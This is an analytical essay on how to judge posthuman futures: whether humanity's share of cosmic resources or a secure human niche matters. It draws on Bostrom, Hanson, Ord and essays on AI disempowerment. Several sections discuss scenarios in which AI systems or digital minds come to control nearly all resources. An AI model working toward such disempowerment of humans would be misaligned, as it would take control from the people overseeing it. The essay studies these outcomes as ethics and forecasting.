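# Human Influence over the Long-Term Future versus a Preserved Human Niche

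## Two standards for judging the long-term future

A posthuman future is one in which minds far more capable than present humans control most of what happens. These minds might descend from humans, or people might build them. Many would probably be digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be either copies of human brains or new designs. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers and novelists have all described such futures, and in many of them humans survive, often in comfort, inside a civilisation that other minds own and direct. Writers disagree about whether that would be a good outcome or a disaster. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the other minds would feel anything. Much of the rest arises because writers judge the outcome by two different standards.

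Suppose that in the distant future a billion humans live in one solar system. They are healthy and safe, raise families, and do work they care about, and nobody is poor. Minds of another kind control every other star system that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. The humans have no say in what happens there, but it never troubles them.

The share standard measures a future by the fraction of its resources that humans or human values govern. This future is a near-total loss by that standard, since the humans hold one star out of roughly 400 billion billion. The niche standard measures a future by whether humans keep a secure place where they can live well, whatever its size. By that standard the same future is a success, and holding a thousand stars would not make it a greater one. Neither label is an established term, but both ways of judging are easy to find in print.

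### The standards in use

Permanent disempowerment is a state in which humanity survives but can never obtain more than a tiny part of the resources within reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay on the consequences of advanced AI, treats this as a likely result of the current course of AI development. Its view of daily life in such a world is fairly optimistic. Very capable AIs would have no use for humans and so no motive to exploit them, and if the AIs cared about people even slightly, they could provide superb living conditions using very few of their resources. The essay still counts the outcome as a huge loss, because humanity would have given up nearly everything it could have had.

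Part of its reasoning is that a small allotment limits the people inside it. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so a human who wanted to could never grow into a mind as large as those of the ruling AIs. In the very distant future, when the stars have gone out and usable energy runs short, a civilisation with a small stock must shrink or stop sooner than one with a large stock. Even a reader who cares only about the niche has reason to take this seriously, since the size of the allotment affects how long the niche can remain secure.

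*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) takes the opposite attitude. It considers a world in which AIs slowly take over the economy and the decisions that go with it. The essay argues that ordinary people already have no measurable influence on the economy, elections, which technologies arrive, or what the culture will believe in twenty years. Most are still reasonably happy and find meaning in family, friends, work and hobbies, and hardly any want to control the reachable universe. The essay asks why these people should mind if AIs replaced the bankers, engineers and officials who already shape their lives, provided that these people still received some of the new wealth. It estimates that even a billionth of the stars would keep trillions of humans in abundance for billions of years.

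The description of ordinary life is hard to dispute, but the inference from it is weaker. An electorate can swing an election even though no single voter can, whereas in a world that AIs manage there might be no group of humans, however large, able to change course if things went wrong. The essay partly concedes this when it calls the change very bad from the standpoint of a unified humanity, but it replies that nobody lives from that standpoint. That reply works for how people would feel from day to day but is much less convincing about how safe they would be, and the niche standard covers both.

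### Control and values

The phrase "humans or human values" in the definition of the share standard covers two cases. Humans control resources when they decide how to use them. Human values govern resources when whoever holds the resources uses them for ends that humans have, whether lofty or entirely selfish.

A future can meet either standard without meeting the other. A good trustee has full control of a child's inheritance but uses it for the child's benefit. Drivers who each choose their own route can cause a traffic jam that serves none of them. At the scale of a civilisation, a loyal AI might run a galaxy as humans would wish on reflection, without any human giving orders. Humans might also keep every formal power and use a galaxy's resources for an arms race.

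*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* argues that human control over the next million years would not guarantee that anything a present-day person cares about would guide the use of resources at the end of that period. Human values today differ greatly from those of a century ago, let alone ten thousand years ago, and no society has found a way to hand its values down intact.

It therefore matters which version of the share standard a writer means. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts little weight on who governs. It assumes that superintelligent AI will govern in any future that humanity survives, including the ones that go perfectly. It judges outcomes by whether a large share goes to "the future of humanity", which it defines as all the developments and minds that grow out of present human civilisation. These might eventually include few biological humans or none. The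 definition excludes alien AIs unless humanity's own successors come to understand them and, on reflection, welcome them as a good part of that future.

Under a definition like that, the results of the two standards can even reverse. If the last biological humans died out and their faithful digital heirs settled every galaxy, that future would fully meet the share standard but completely fail the niche standard.

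### How much there is to share

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light sent today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this distance is now 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe.

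Spacecraft are slower than light, so they reach fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what a determined civilisation could do with physics already known. In their design, machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers, which fire small self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within range. The whole launch would take no more than about six hours of the Sun's output. The number of galaxies depends heavily on speed:

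| Speed of probes | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | about 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | about 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | about 4.1 billion |

The usual round figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies appears in the bottom row and assumes probes that either brake with antimatter or carry no braking rocket. Probes that brake with nuclear fission, the most conservative design, reach only the number in the first row. Ord's total is larger because it counts the galaxies a signal at light speed could reach, which fill nearly twice the volume that the fastest probes cover, and because he assumes more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume. Both calculations assume the standard model of cosmic expansion and ignore the chance that another civilization might reach these galaxies first.

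*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) also uses a figure of 4 billion galaxies, but as a rough average between a civilisation that never leaves our small group of galaxies and one that reaches all 20 billion. An even spread between those limits would average 10 billion. The match with Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is therefore more coincidence than confirmation. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, 4 billion galaxies hold 4×10^20 stars, which is also the number in *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI. For light signals, *A Map of the Universe*, a paper on cosmic cartography, gives about 2×10^21 stars, which fits Ord's count of galaxies well.

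The best-known estimate of how many people all this could support is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and it has two parts. For biological humans, Bostrom supposes that probes reach about 10^20 stars, that one star in ten has a planet people could live on or make livable, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that makes about 10^35 human lives.

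The estimate for digital people is based on computing power. If solar collectors surrounded each star, computers working close to the physical limit of energy efficiency could use its light to perform about 10^47 operations a second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so 10^20 stars would allow 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of online notes on the book, reports the same total. Bostrom assumes that running a human brain in software takes about 10^18 operations a second, so a hundred years of such a life would take about 10^27. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

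As Newberry points out, these are estimates of how many lives could exist, not how many will. Bostrom meant them as low estimates. A billion people per planet is fewer than Earth holds now, and the digital sum counts only energy from starlight, although stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light. The digital estimate also depends on its inputs. Newberry allots 20 watts to each digital person, about what a human brain uses, and 1% of the starlight to all of them together, and gets around 10^54 lives. Arbital's figures for computing power and for the needs of a mind imply about 10^26 digital people per star at any one time, while Bostrom's imply 10^29. All of these digital estimates make the much bigger assumption that a brain running in software has a life at all, and one that counts as much as a human life.

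The exact exponent hardly matters for the two standards. If a billion people live in one solar system until the Sun begins to die, in about five billion years, that makes about 5×10^16 lives, a negligible fraction of either 10^35 or 10^58. But Newberry estimates that the Sun's energy could support around 20 quintillion biological humans, so the niche could hold far more than a billion people.

In its case for the niche, *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* overstates how many galaxies a billionth of the stars would amount to. It gives a figure of hundreds because it starts from all the galaxies in the observable universe and assumes that a large fraction of them are within reach. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is about four on Armstrong and Sandberg's count, or twenty on Ord's. The argument still holds with the smaller figures, because four galaxies contain hundreds of billions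 of stars and trillions of people could live around a single star.

Ord also estimates how much humanity would lose by waiting. Each year of delay before setting out loses about three galaxies, which is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. A delay of a thousand years would lose one part in five million. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies this to AI policy. If building superintelligent AI soon means keeping only a tiny fraction of the cosmos, while building it carefully in a thousand years might mean keeping much more, then waiting is far better by the share standard, as long as humanity can survive the wait.

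### The linear view

Many arguments for the share standard rest on a linear view of value, on which twice the resources, equally well used, make a future twice as good. A simple formula shows what such a view implies:

V = h·v(H) + (1 − h)·v(O)

V is the value of the whole future, h is the share of resources that human values govern, and 1 − h is the share that goes to everyone else. Human values produce v(H) of value per unit of resources, and the others produce v(O). For convenience, v(H) is set to 1, so a future scores 1 if human values govern all of its resources and those resources are used well.

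Now let h be one billionth. If the others produce nothing of value, because they feel nothing and make nothing worth having, then v(O) is 0 and V is one billionth, the same near-total loss as under the share standard. If the others use resources just as well as human values would, then v(O) and V are both 1. This future is as good as a fully human one, even though the humans have the same four galaxies and the same lives as in the first case.

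So on a linear view, V depends far more on v(O) than on h. If the others do only a millionth as well as human values would, they still produce a thousand times as much value as the humans do with their billionth. If the others instead filled their galaxies with suffering, so that v(O) fell to minus one hundredth, V would also be about minus one hundredth, and no amount of happiness in the niche would noticeably change it.

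Under the formula, moving one more unit of resources from the others to human values changes V by v(H) − v(O), which is positive only when human values make better use of the unit. If the others are what philosophers call super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than any human, then v(O) exceeds 1 and each extra unit under human control makes the future worse.

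The linear view and the share standard are different positions, though people often treat them as the same. The share standard follows from the linear view only with the added premise that minds that don't share human values would produce little or nothing of worth. Anyone who holds that premise needs to defend it with an argument about what those minds are like.

The formula simplifies in other ways. It adds the two parts as if neither affected the other's value, so it cannot represent the possibility that a cosmos with many kinds of civilisation is better than the sum of its parts. It uses a single average for the others, who might range from morally admirable beings to machines without consciousness. Fixing v(H) at 1 also assumes that resources would be used well under human values, which is open to doubt.

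### A bounded measure, as an illustration

On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, so extra resources add less and less. Many people feel something similar about their own lives, where going from hunger to comfort matters more than going from one mansion to two. There is no agreed way to extend this feeling to galaxies. One way to illustrate the general effect is to divide the logarithm of the resources humans hold by the logarithm of all resources. The logarithm (to base ten) is the number of times one must multiply by ten, starting from one, to reach a number, so each tenfold increase in human resources adds the same amount of value.

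The unit for the curve is present human energy use. Ord puts this at 12 trillion watts, while counts that include all primary energy come closer to 20 trillion. The Sun gives off about 4×10^26 watts, or about 2×10^13 times the larger figure. Multiplying by 10^11 stars per galaxy and 4×10^9 galaxies gives 8×10^33, or roughly 10^34 times what humanity uses now. The base-10 logarithms of the solar and total multiples are 13.3 and 33.9, so the solar system in the example scores 13.3 divided by 33.9, or about 39%. The table compares this measure with the linear one.

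| What human values govern | Linear value if v(O) = 0 | Linear value if v(O) = 1 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 2.5×10^-21 | 1 | 39% |
| One galaxy | 2.5×10^-10 | 1 | 72% |
| One part in a billion | 10^-9 | 1 | 73% |
| One part in ten thousand | 0.0001 | 1 | 88% |
| Half of everything | 0.5 | 1 | 99% |

The niche scores fairly well in the logarithmic column. A single galaxy, which is worth almost nothing on the linear view with v(O) at 0, gets almost three quarters of the maximum score, and one part in ten thousand scores only 12 points less than everything. The two measures also lead to very different choices about gambles. Suppose a person can have either one solar system for certain or a one-in-a-trillion chance of the whole cosmos, with nothing of value otherwise. Someone using the first column would take the gamble, while someone using the last would refuse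 it.

The curve is only an illustration. Nobody has discovered that value follows a logarithm, and the scores depend on choices that have no deep justification. Using Ord's figures for human energy use and for the output of everything reachable changes the scores by only about a point. The choice of unit matters far more. The lone solar system would score 53% if the unit were the energy use of one average person, about ten billion times smaller than the unit chosen above, and zero if it were the output of the Sun. With the unit chosen above, all of humanity as it lives today scores zero, which few people would accept as a judgement on the present world. Extinction has no score at all, because zero has no logarithm. A logarithm also has no upper limit, so the curve stops at 100% only because the reachable universe is finite.

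The illustration also leaves out all other minds. A happy galaxy of humans scores 72% whether the remaining galaxies are full of joy, empty or full of misery. Someone could fix this by adding a second term for everyone else, but would then have to decide whether each additional amount of suffering also counts for less as the total grows. The illustration shows only that a person can accept every number about the size of the cosmos and still deny that a small human share is a small fraction of what matters.

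### Families of ethical theory

Behind the choice between the standards lie older disagreements in ethics. Four families of view come up again and again.

The total view holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. If wellbeing grows in proportion to resources, this is a linear view. The total view attaches no special importance to humans, so a happy digital mind counts for as much as an equally happy person. Someone who holds this view could therefore think the billion-human future is very bad or very good, depending on who lives around the other stars.

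Person-affecting views hold that what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and that creating new happy people is not in itself a reason to act. On these views, the trillions of people who might have lived in distant galaxies lose nothing by never existing, so the small human share is no great tragedy, and the niche standard comes close to stating what matters. These views also undermine the case for waiting a thousand years before building superintelligent AI, because everyone now alive would be dead by then unless medicine advanced greatly without it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* acknowledges that most of the remaining arguments against delay are person-affecting, but is dismissive of them.

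Some people value the human species for its own sake, much as others value an old language or a forest. They would consider human extinction a loss even if happier beings replaced humanity. A preserved niche prevents that loss. It is less clear how much a larger niche would add, since the species can survive within one solar system.

Views centred on self-rule hold that it matters whether people govern their own lives, not only whether those lives go well. These views do not fully match either standard. A small human world might satisfy them if it made its own laws and nobody could overrule it, but might not if it were under a kindly guardian, even with the same comforts. A human empire of a million galaxies would not satisfy them if one family made every decision.

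### What to ask of each future

These disagreements suggest four questions to put to any proposed future:

1. Who governs what share of the resources, and is it humans themselves or only human values that do the governing?
2. How do the humans fare, in their own lives and in the power they have over them?
3. What is the rest of the future like, and is there anyone in it for whom things go well or badly?
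4. How secure is the arrangement, and what would stop the stronger party from ending it?

The story of the billion humans is enough to answer the first question fully and most of the second. It contains nothing about the third, although on a linear view nearly everything depends on that question. Its only answer to the fourth is an assumption that nothing from outside disturbs the human system, with no reason why the owners of 400 billion billion stars would keep leaving one star alone.

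## Humans who survive with a shrinking share: Bostrom's evolutionary scenario

Ordinary competition might be enough to leave the billion humans with only their one solar system, without a war or anyone deciding on it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how minds that do nothing but grow could come to own almost everything, while minds that enjoy their lives continue in the same numbers as before. He considers this a disaster even if the survivors keep everything they had.

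Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after Voltaire's optimist. This view holds that because evolution and history have produced ever more complex and capable life, they will probably keep leading somewhere good. Bostrom replies that the record may owe a lot to luck. Even if life died out early on 999 of every thousand planets, any observers would live on one of the lucky ones and look back on an unbroken run of success. And even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, future development could go in another direction. He doesn't predict that this will happen, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it won't.

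### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. In the first, the mindless outsourcers, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect parts from different people. Parts built to a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standards spread. An upload who rents the best arithmetic module does better than one who does her own sums. Eventually, uploads also do better if they rent a module to decide what to do with their money and their lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are free to do so but fall behind.

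This process might end with systems far cleverer than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which are complicated and effective but which most people value only for what they do for the conscious people in them. He objects to a rich society with nobody in it to benefit, not to silicon as such.

The scenario assumes that splitting minds into parts gives a competitive advantage. Bostrom concedes that the parts might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this, since human minds evolved under the limits of neurons. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) offers a 1967 experiment as an illustration. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies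 to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because it no longer had to make a protein coat and shorter strands copied faster. The experiment shows selection removing what is no longer useful, but the RNA only had to copy itself. Minds in an economy would have many different problems to solve, and consciousness might help with some of them.

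In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and games because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If anyone can copy minds, the most successful might be one that works nonstop at something dull. Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as signals of quality, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could verify its quality with fewer resources. And many displays that take great effort or risk, such as gang violence, have no value in themselves.

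Competition seems much gentler than this today. Bostrom argues that this is because humans are out of balance with their circumstances. Most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, and average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Uploads could reverse this, since their population might double in days. If one upload and its copies doubled every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year, while a ship travelling at the speed of light would be less than a quarter of the way to the nearest star. No economy could grow that fast, so unrestricted copying would push the average income down to roughly the cost of running a mind. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would quickly go bankrupt. The same problem would arise inside a preserved niche if nobody limited the number of minds living there.

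The worry has since moved from uploads to AI. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes the fear that AIs able to copy themselves very quickly would compete until only values that help them spread remained.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for minds that remain conscious and still do things they enjoy for their own sake. An upload or an artificial mind could qualify, but a person who gave up everything else for growth would not. He is therefore concerned more with human values than with human control.

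Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents could lose to their rivals in two senses. In one, the rivals gradually take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, which is how competition between species usually ends. In the other, the eudaemonic agents live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the wealth keeps shrinking.

A simple calculation shows how different the second sense could feel to the agents themselves. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with half of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 5%. Their share falls to about 2% after a century and to less than four billionths after five centuries. Yet if their numbers have stayed the same, each of them is then about 145 times richer than at the start.

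Bostrom doubts that they could keep their rivals from seizing their property in the long run. But he maintains that the outcome would be a disaster even if they could. Spelled out, his argument runs like this:

1. There is a limited stock of matter, energy and space, and whoever uses part of it prevents others from using that part.
2. The rivals are more efficient by assumption, so they reach most of the unclaimed resources first. Secure property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already own or manage to claim in time.
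3. If the rivals hadn't taken these resources, eudaemonic agents would have used them for something more meaningful.
4. The rivals' own use of the resources produces little of value.
5. A much larger amount of worthwhile life would be much better than the amount that survives.
6. So the world loses most of the value it could have had, even though no survivor is worse off than before.

Bostrom states the first four steps more or less openly, comparing the rivals to a fire that consumes everything in its path. He leaves the fifth unstated, but without it the scenario would be a lost opportunity rather than a disaster.

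### Dropping the premises

In the linear formula, the fourth step sets v(O), the value the others produce per unit of resources, close to zero. With a eudaemonic share of four billionths, even a v(O) of one hundredth would make the future 2.5 million times better than a v(O) of zero would, but only about a hundredth as good as the best future.

The spread of farming left hunter-gatherers with a shrinking share of this kind. Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses it as his main example of a change that competition forced on people. Farmland fed more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the people they displaced, and Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen the change. Hunter-gatherers now hold a negligible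 part of the world's wealth. Even so, few people today would call the modern world a near-total loss, because the lives of the farmers' descendants matter too.

Mindless outsourcers would differ from farmers in this respect, so the first scenario satisfies the fourth step by construction. It is less clear whether the second does, because its workers have experiences. Assadi notes that selection for good workers might favour minds that enjoy their work more, or minds that are more afraid of doing it badly. Because the workers would hold nearly all resources, that difference could decide whether the future as a whole is good or terrible.

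Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, also questions how bleak a fully competitive world would be. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and even less hopeful about kindness to the weak. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen. Bostrom's argument can't settle whether the lives of humanity's successors would have value, because he assumes an answer in his scenarios.

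The fifth step fails on a bounded view, where total value has an upper limit. In the arithmetic above, the number of survivors stays the same and their wealth grows 145 times, so by that measure their part of the world has improved or at least held steady. Anything they might have added in other galaxies would have brought the total only slightly closer to its limit. Person-affecting views have a similar implication, although the survivors could still complain if their property limited how far their minds could grow.

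Bostrom's third step requires that at least some eudaemonic agents would settle distant stars and fill the space with more lives like their own. If eudaemonic agents are mostly people who like their homes, friends and hobbies, they might leave those stars alone forever. A rival who settled the stars would then take nothing they would have used, so Bostrom could not count it as a loss.

### A goal that contains both standards

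Bostrom says a policy should aim to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, "or at any rate to prevent this quantity from falling to zero". The first part of this goal is close to the share standard, and the second is a bare version of the niche standard. He treats the second as a fallback and doesn't say how much of the first to risk to secure it. A policy with a 50% chance of the whole cosmos and a 50% chance of extinction does well by the first part, while one that guarantees a single solar system and nothing more does well by the second.

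The first half is also about a quantity, whereas the share standard is about a fraction. Bostrom accepts a smaller fraction if the total grows enough to make up for it, and he gives the example of robots that own property and make everyone richer but feel nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that their slowest probes could reach 116 million galaxies and their fastest 4.1 billion. Suppose, for example, that eudaemonic agents could build only the slowest probes by themselves. If mindless engineers designed the fastest ones and kept 97% of the galaxies in exchange, the eudaemonic agents would still have 123 million, slightly more than they could reach alone.

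Such bargains cannot continue indefinitely, however, because the cosmic endowment is finite. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner and technology has stopped improving, one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one, so the quantity of resources a side holds and its fraction of the total rise and fall together.

### Keeping a niche open

Bostrom argues that fitter minds don't deserve to win just because they are fitter. He points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody would think its victory was good. To resist such an outcome, he says, society could either prevent the dangerous kinds of mind from appearing or change the conditions so that the eudaemonic kind does well.

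Bostrom thinks the first would fail. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes in software, but new kinds of mind could also come from learning, growing up, enhancement, or unforeseen combinations of modules. Blocking all of these might require a society to forbid personal experiment and social change altogether, and he finds such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Even that would not be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. They would have to disappear from the population, and he knows of no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

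The other approach is to change what succeeds. A ban on outsourcing would be one crude way to do this, but it would lose the gains from outsourcing. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the tax would sustain eudaemonic minds.

The size of the tax depends on how much one wants to preserve. If *h* is the eudaemonic share of wealth and *g* is the gap between the two growth rates, then keeping the share constant takes an annual tax on the rivals' wealth of

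t = h × g

With the growth rates used earlier, *g* is four percentage points. Holding the eudaemonic share at one half would take a tax of 2% a year, with all the proceeds going to the eudaemonic side. Holding it at one part in a thousand would take only 0.004% a year. A niche that only has to keep the same absolute size would need protection but no subsidy in this example, because its own wealth is growing.

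People who value eudaemonic life could in principle pay for it themselves, but Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market would still supply too little of it. First, immensely powerful rivals might seize the eudaemonic agents' property or obtain laws that favour their own interests. Second, over very long periods some eudaemonic agents or their offspring would change their values, and the group would shrink unless as many others adopted eudaemonic values. As a partial safeguard, he suggests that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to undo changes it would not have approved of beforehand. Third, people may free ride. A million people might all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

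### The singleton as guardian

Bostrom concludes that if competition is heading for one of his scenarios, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code widespread enough to enforce itself. It would not need to interfere much in daily life, but it would have to enforce a few basic laws, such as the tax and the protection of property, and prevent anything inside or outside it from overturning them.

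Bostrom argues that a single country could not do this alone, because selection would resume between countries. A country that taxed its most productive members to support music and friendship would grow more slowly than one that didn't. It would eventually become marginal or drop the policy, and it might drop it early if it foresaw this.

The argument is much stronger for a large share than for a small niche. In the example, a country that keeps half of its wealth eudaemonic grows by 3% a year against its rivals' 5%, and falls behind within decades. A country that keeps one part in a thousand grows by 4.996%. It would take about 18,000 years to slip to half of its rivals' size, but growth of 5% a year would exhaust the whole cosmic endowment in about 1,600 years. Keeping a small niche would therefore hardly disadvantage a power in this kind of competition. Bostrom's case for a singleton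 is stronger where a tiny lead wins everything, or where the strong can attack the weak at little loss to themselves.

He also considers what would happen if everyone fought over resources. Each alliance would probably include both kinds of mind. If advanced minds could prove that their commitments were permanent, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on terms that protected them forever. The victorious alliance would then be a singleton, but fighting would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one. To hold a singleton together across galaxies, he suggests giving every coloniser a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, and delaying wide settlement until that technique is reliable.

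### Objections to the guardian

Bostrom admits that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), explains why that risk is serious. A totalitarian regime survives only if each generation of leaders believes in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. A world state would have no rivals to fall behind. In a later chapter quoted by Assadi, Caplan adds that such a state could stagnate safely, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not move to another country.

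A singleton that guards a niche for billions of years must be able to defeat every challenge to its constitution, and that ability would preserve a cruel constitution just as well. Bostrom thinks a singleton could permit novelty and experiment, because it could step in later if something went wrong. Carlsmith worries more about how top-down control tends to work in practice, and lists stagnation, incompetence and uniformity among the dangers. His view is still close to Bostrom's, because he believes the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over locust-like competitors.

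The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that a world government might decay, with no outsider to take over when it failed. In *Will World Government Rot?* he draws analogies to large software systems, which become harder to change until someone replaces them; old firms, which grow more slowly than young ones; industries with very few firms, which innovate less; and empires, which rise and fall. He presents rot as a question to investigate and wonders whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough to prevent it. Such a design would suit the minimal kind of singleton that Bostrom has in mind. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says that a world government that works well but has bad values would be worse than one that decays. He also fears that a world government might forbid settling the universe. That would be an enormous loss by the share standard, but a secure niche on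 Earth could survive it unharmed.

Others doubt that a singleton could succeed, or that it is the only remedy. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail but gives little argument for this. Assadi identifies two alternatives, one of which is strong coordination among independent powers. His small-scale example is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots, moved to the next spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because a lasting agreement among all the great powers would count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

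The other alternative is a strong advantage for defence. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, eudaemonic agents can ignore more competitive neighbours. They could also expand as fast as anyone else at first, then enjoy their lives once they were safe. This works best if they can leave the labour to others, and Carlsmith distinguishes the labour from the values that direct it. A guard can protect children without loving them as their parents do, and mindless machines could likewise do all the competing for minds that still enjoy music and friendship.

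Locusts might nevertheless keep an edge, since they would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody can bargain with them to stop when burning is what they want. How much this matters depends on whether the physics of war in space favours attack or defence. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that it favours defence, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy roughly 20% of the future's value. Others in the discussion asked what justified that confidence and raised the possibility of weapons that destroy territory without capturing it.

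Assadi's historical example of a defensive advantage is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected their way of life from farming societies until outsiders had ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually create a much larger barrier by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another, but that will take tens of billions of years.

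## Humans living on their property in an economy run by digital minds

Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from stronger rivals in the long run. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy in which biological humans would depend on protecting theirs. They are not conquered, but they can no longer compete for work, so they retire and live on rents and investments while digital minds do nearly all the work.

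The other minds are uploads, which Hanson calls "ems", short for brain emulations. An em keeps the mental habits of the person it copies, and a firm that needs a million skilled workers can train one em and copy it. Hanson assumes this becomes cheap, perhaps within a century, and works out the consequences with standard economics and other sciences. Competition among copies pushes most wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, which is too low for any human to compete. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he predicts that all humans will soon have to retire, though collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. Ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

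The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson estimated that an em economy would double roughly every month, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He bases the number on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on the historical pattern that farming economies grew faster than foraging ones and industrial economies grew faster than farming ones. Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson lacks. Three eras are a short series from which to predict a fourth. Hanson uses the same pattern to predict that the em era will last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

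Hanson compares the place of humans in this economy to that of foragers and subsistence farmers today, whom industry has marginalised. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls this a bizarre use of "marginalised", given that the humans are enjoying a comfortable retirement. Both descriptions are accurate, since humans are marginal by the share standard but do well by the niche standard.

Hanson calls the ems the reader's descendants, no stranger to people today than people today would seem to their own ancestors. They work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task, but they need never feel hunger or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He reports that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an economy that copies its most willing workers would fill up with minds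 that approve of it. Still, if ems' lives count as human lives do, then v(O), the value other minds produce per unit of resources, is well above zero.

The human share may not fall at all if emulations count as human. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, says in episode *48* (2026) that he would consider an emulation of a human to be a human. On that definition, humans run the whole em economy. They would not be representative of humanity, however, if most wages go to copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people, as Hanson expects.

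Hanson also expected that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. But AI systems that copy no particular brain already do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The workers in an economy like Hanson's may therefore be AI systems of this other kind. The main reason to think that ems' lives would count is that ems would closely copy people, whose lives do count, and that reason would not apply to these systems.

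### Getting richer while owning less

Suppose that humans begin with half of all wealth and that total wealth doubles every month. Humans consume 1% of their wealth per doubling and reinvest the rest. After n doublings their share is

share = 0.5 × 0.99^n

and their wealth is 1.98^n times what it was at the start.

| Doublings | Time at one a month | Human share | Human wealth, compared with the start |
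|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 44% | 3,600 times |
| 24 | 2 years | 39% | 13 million times |
| 69 | 5 years 9 months | 25% | 3×10^20 times |
| 113 | 9 years 5 months | 16% | 3×10^33 times |

The human share halves in less than six years. That is a serious loss by the share standard, but conditions are better than ever by the niche standard.

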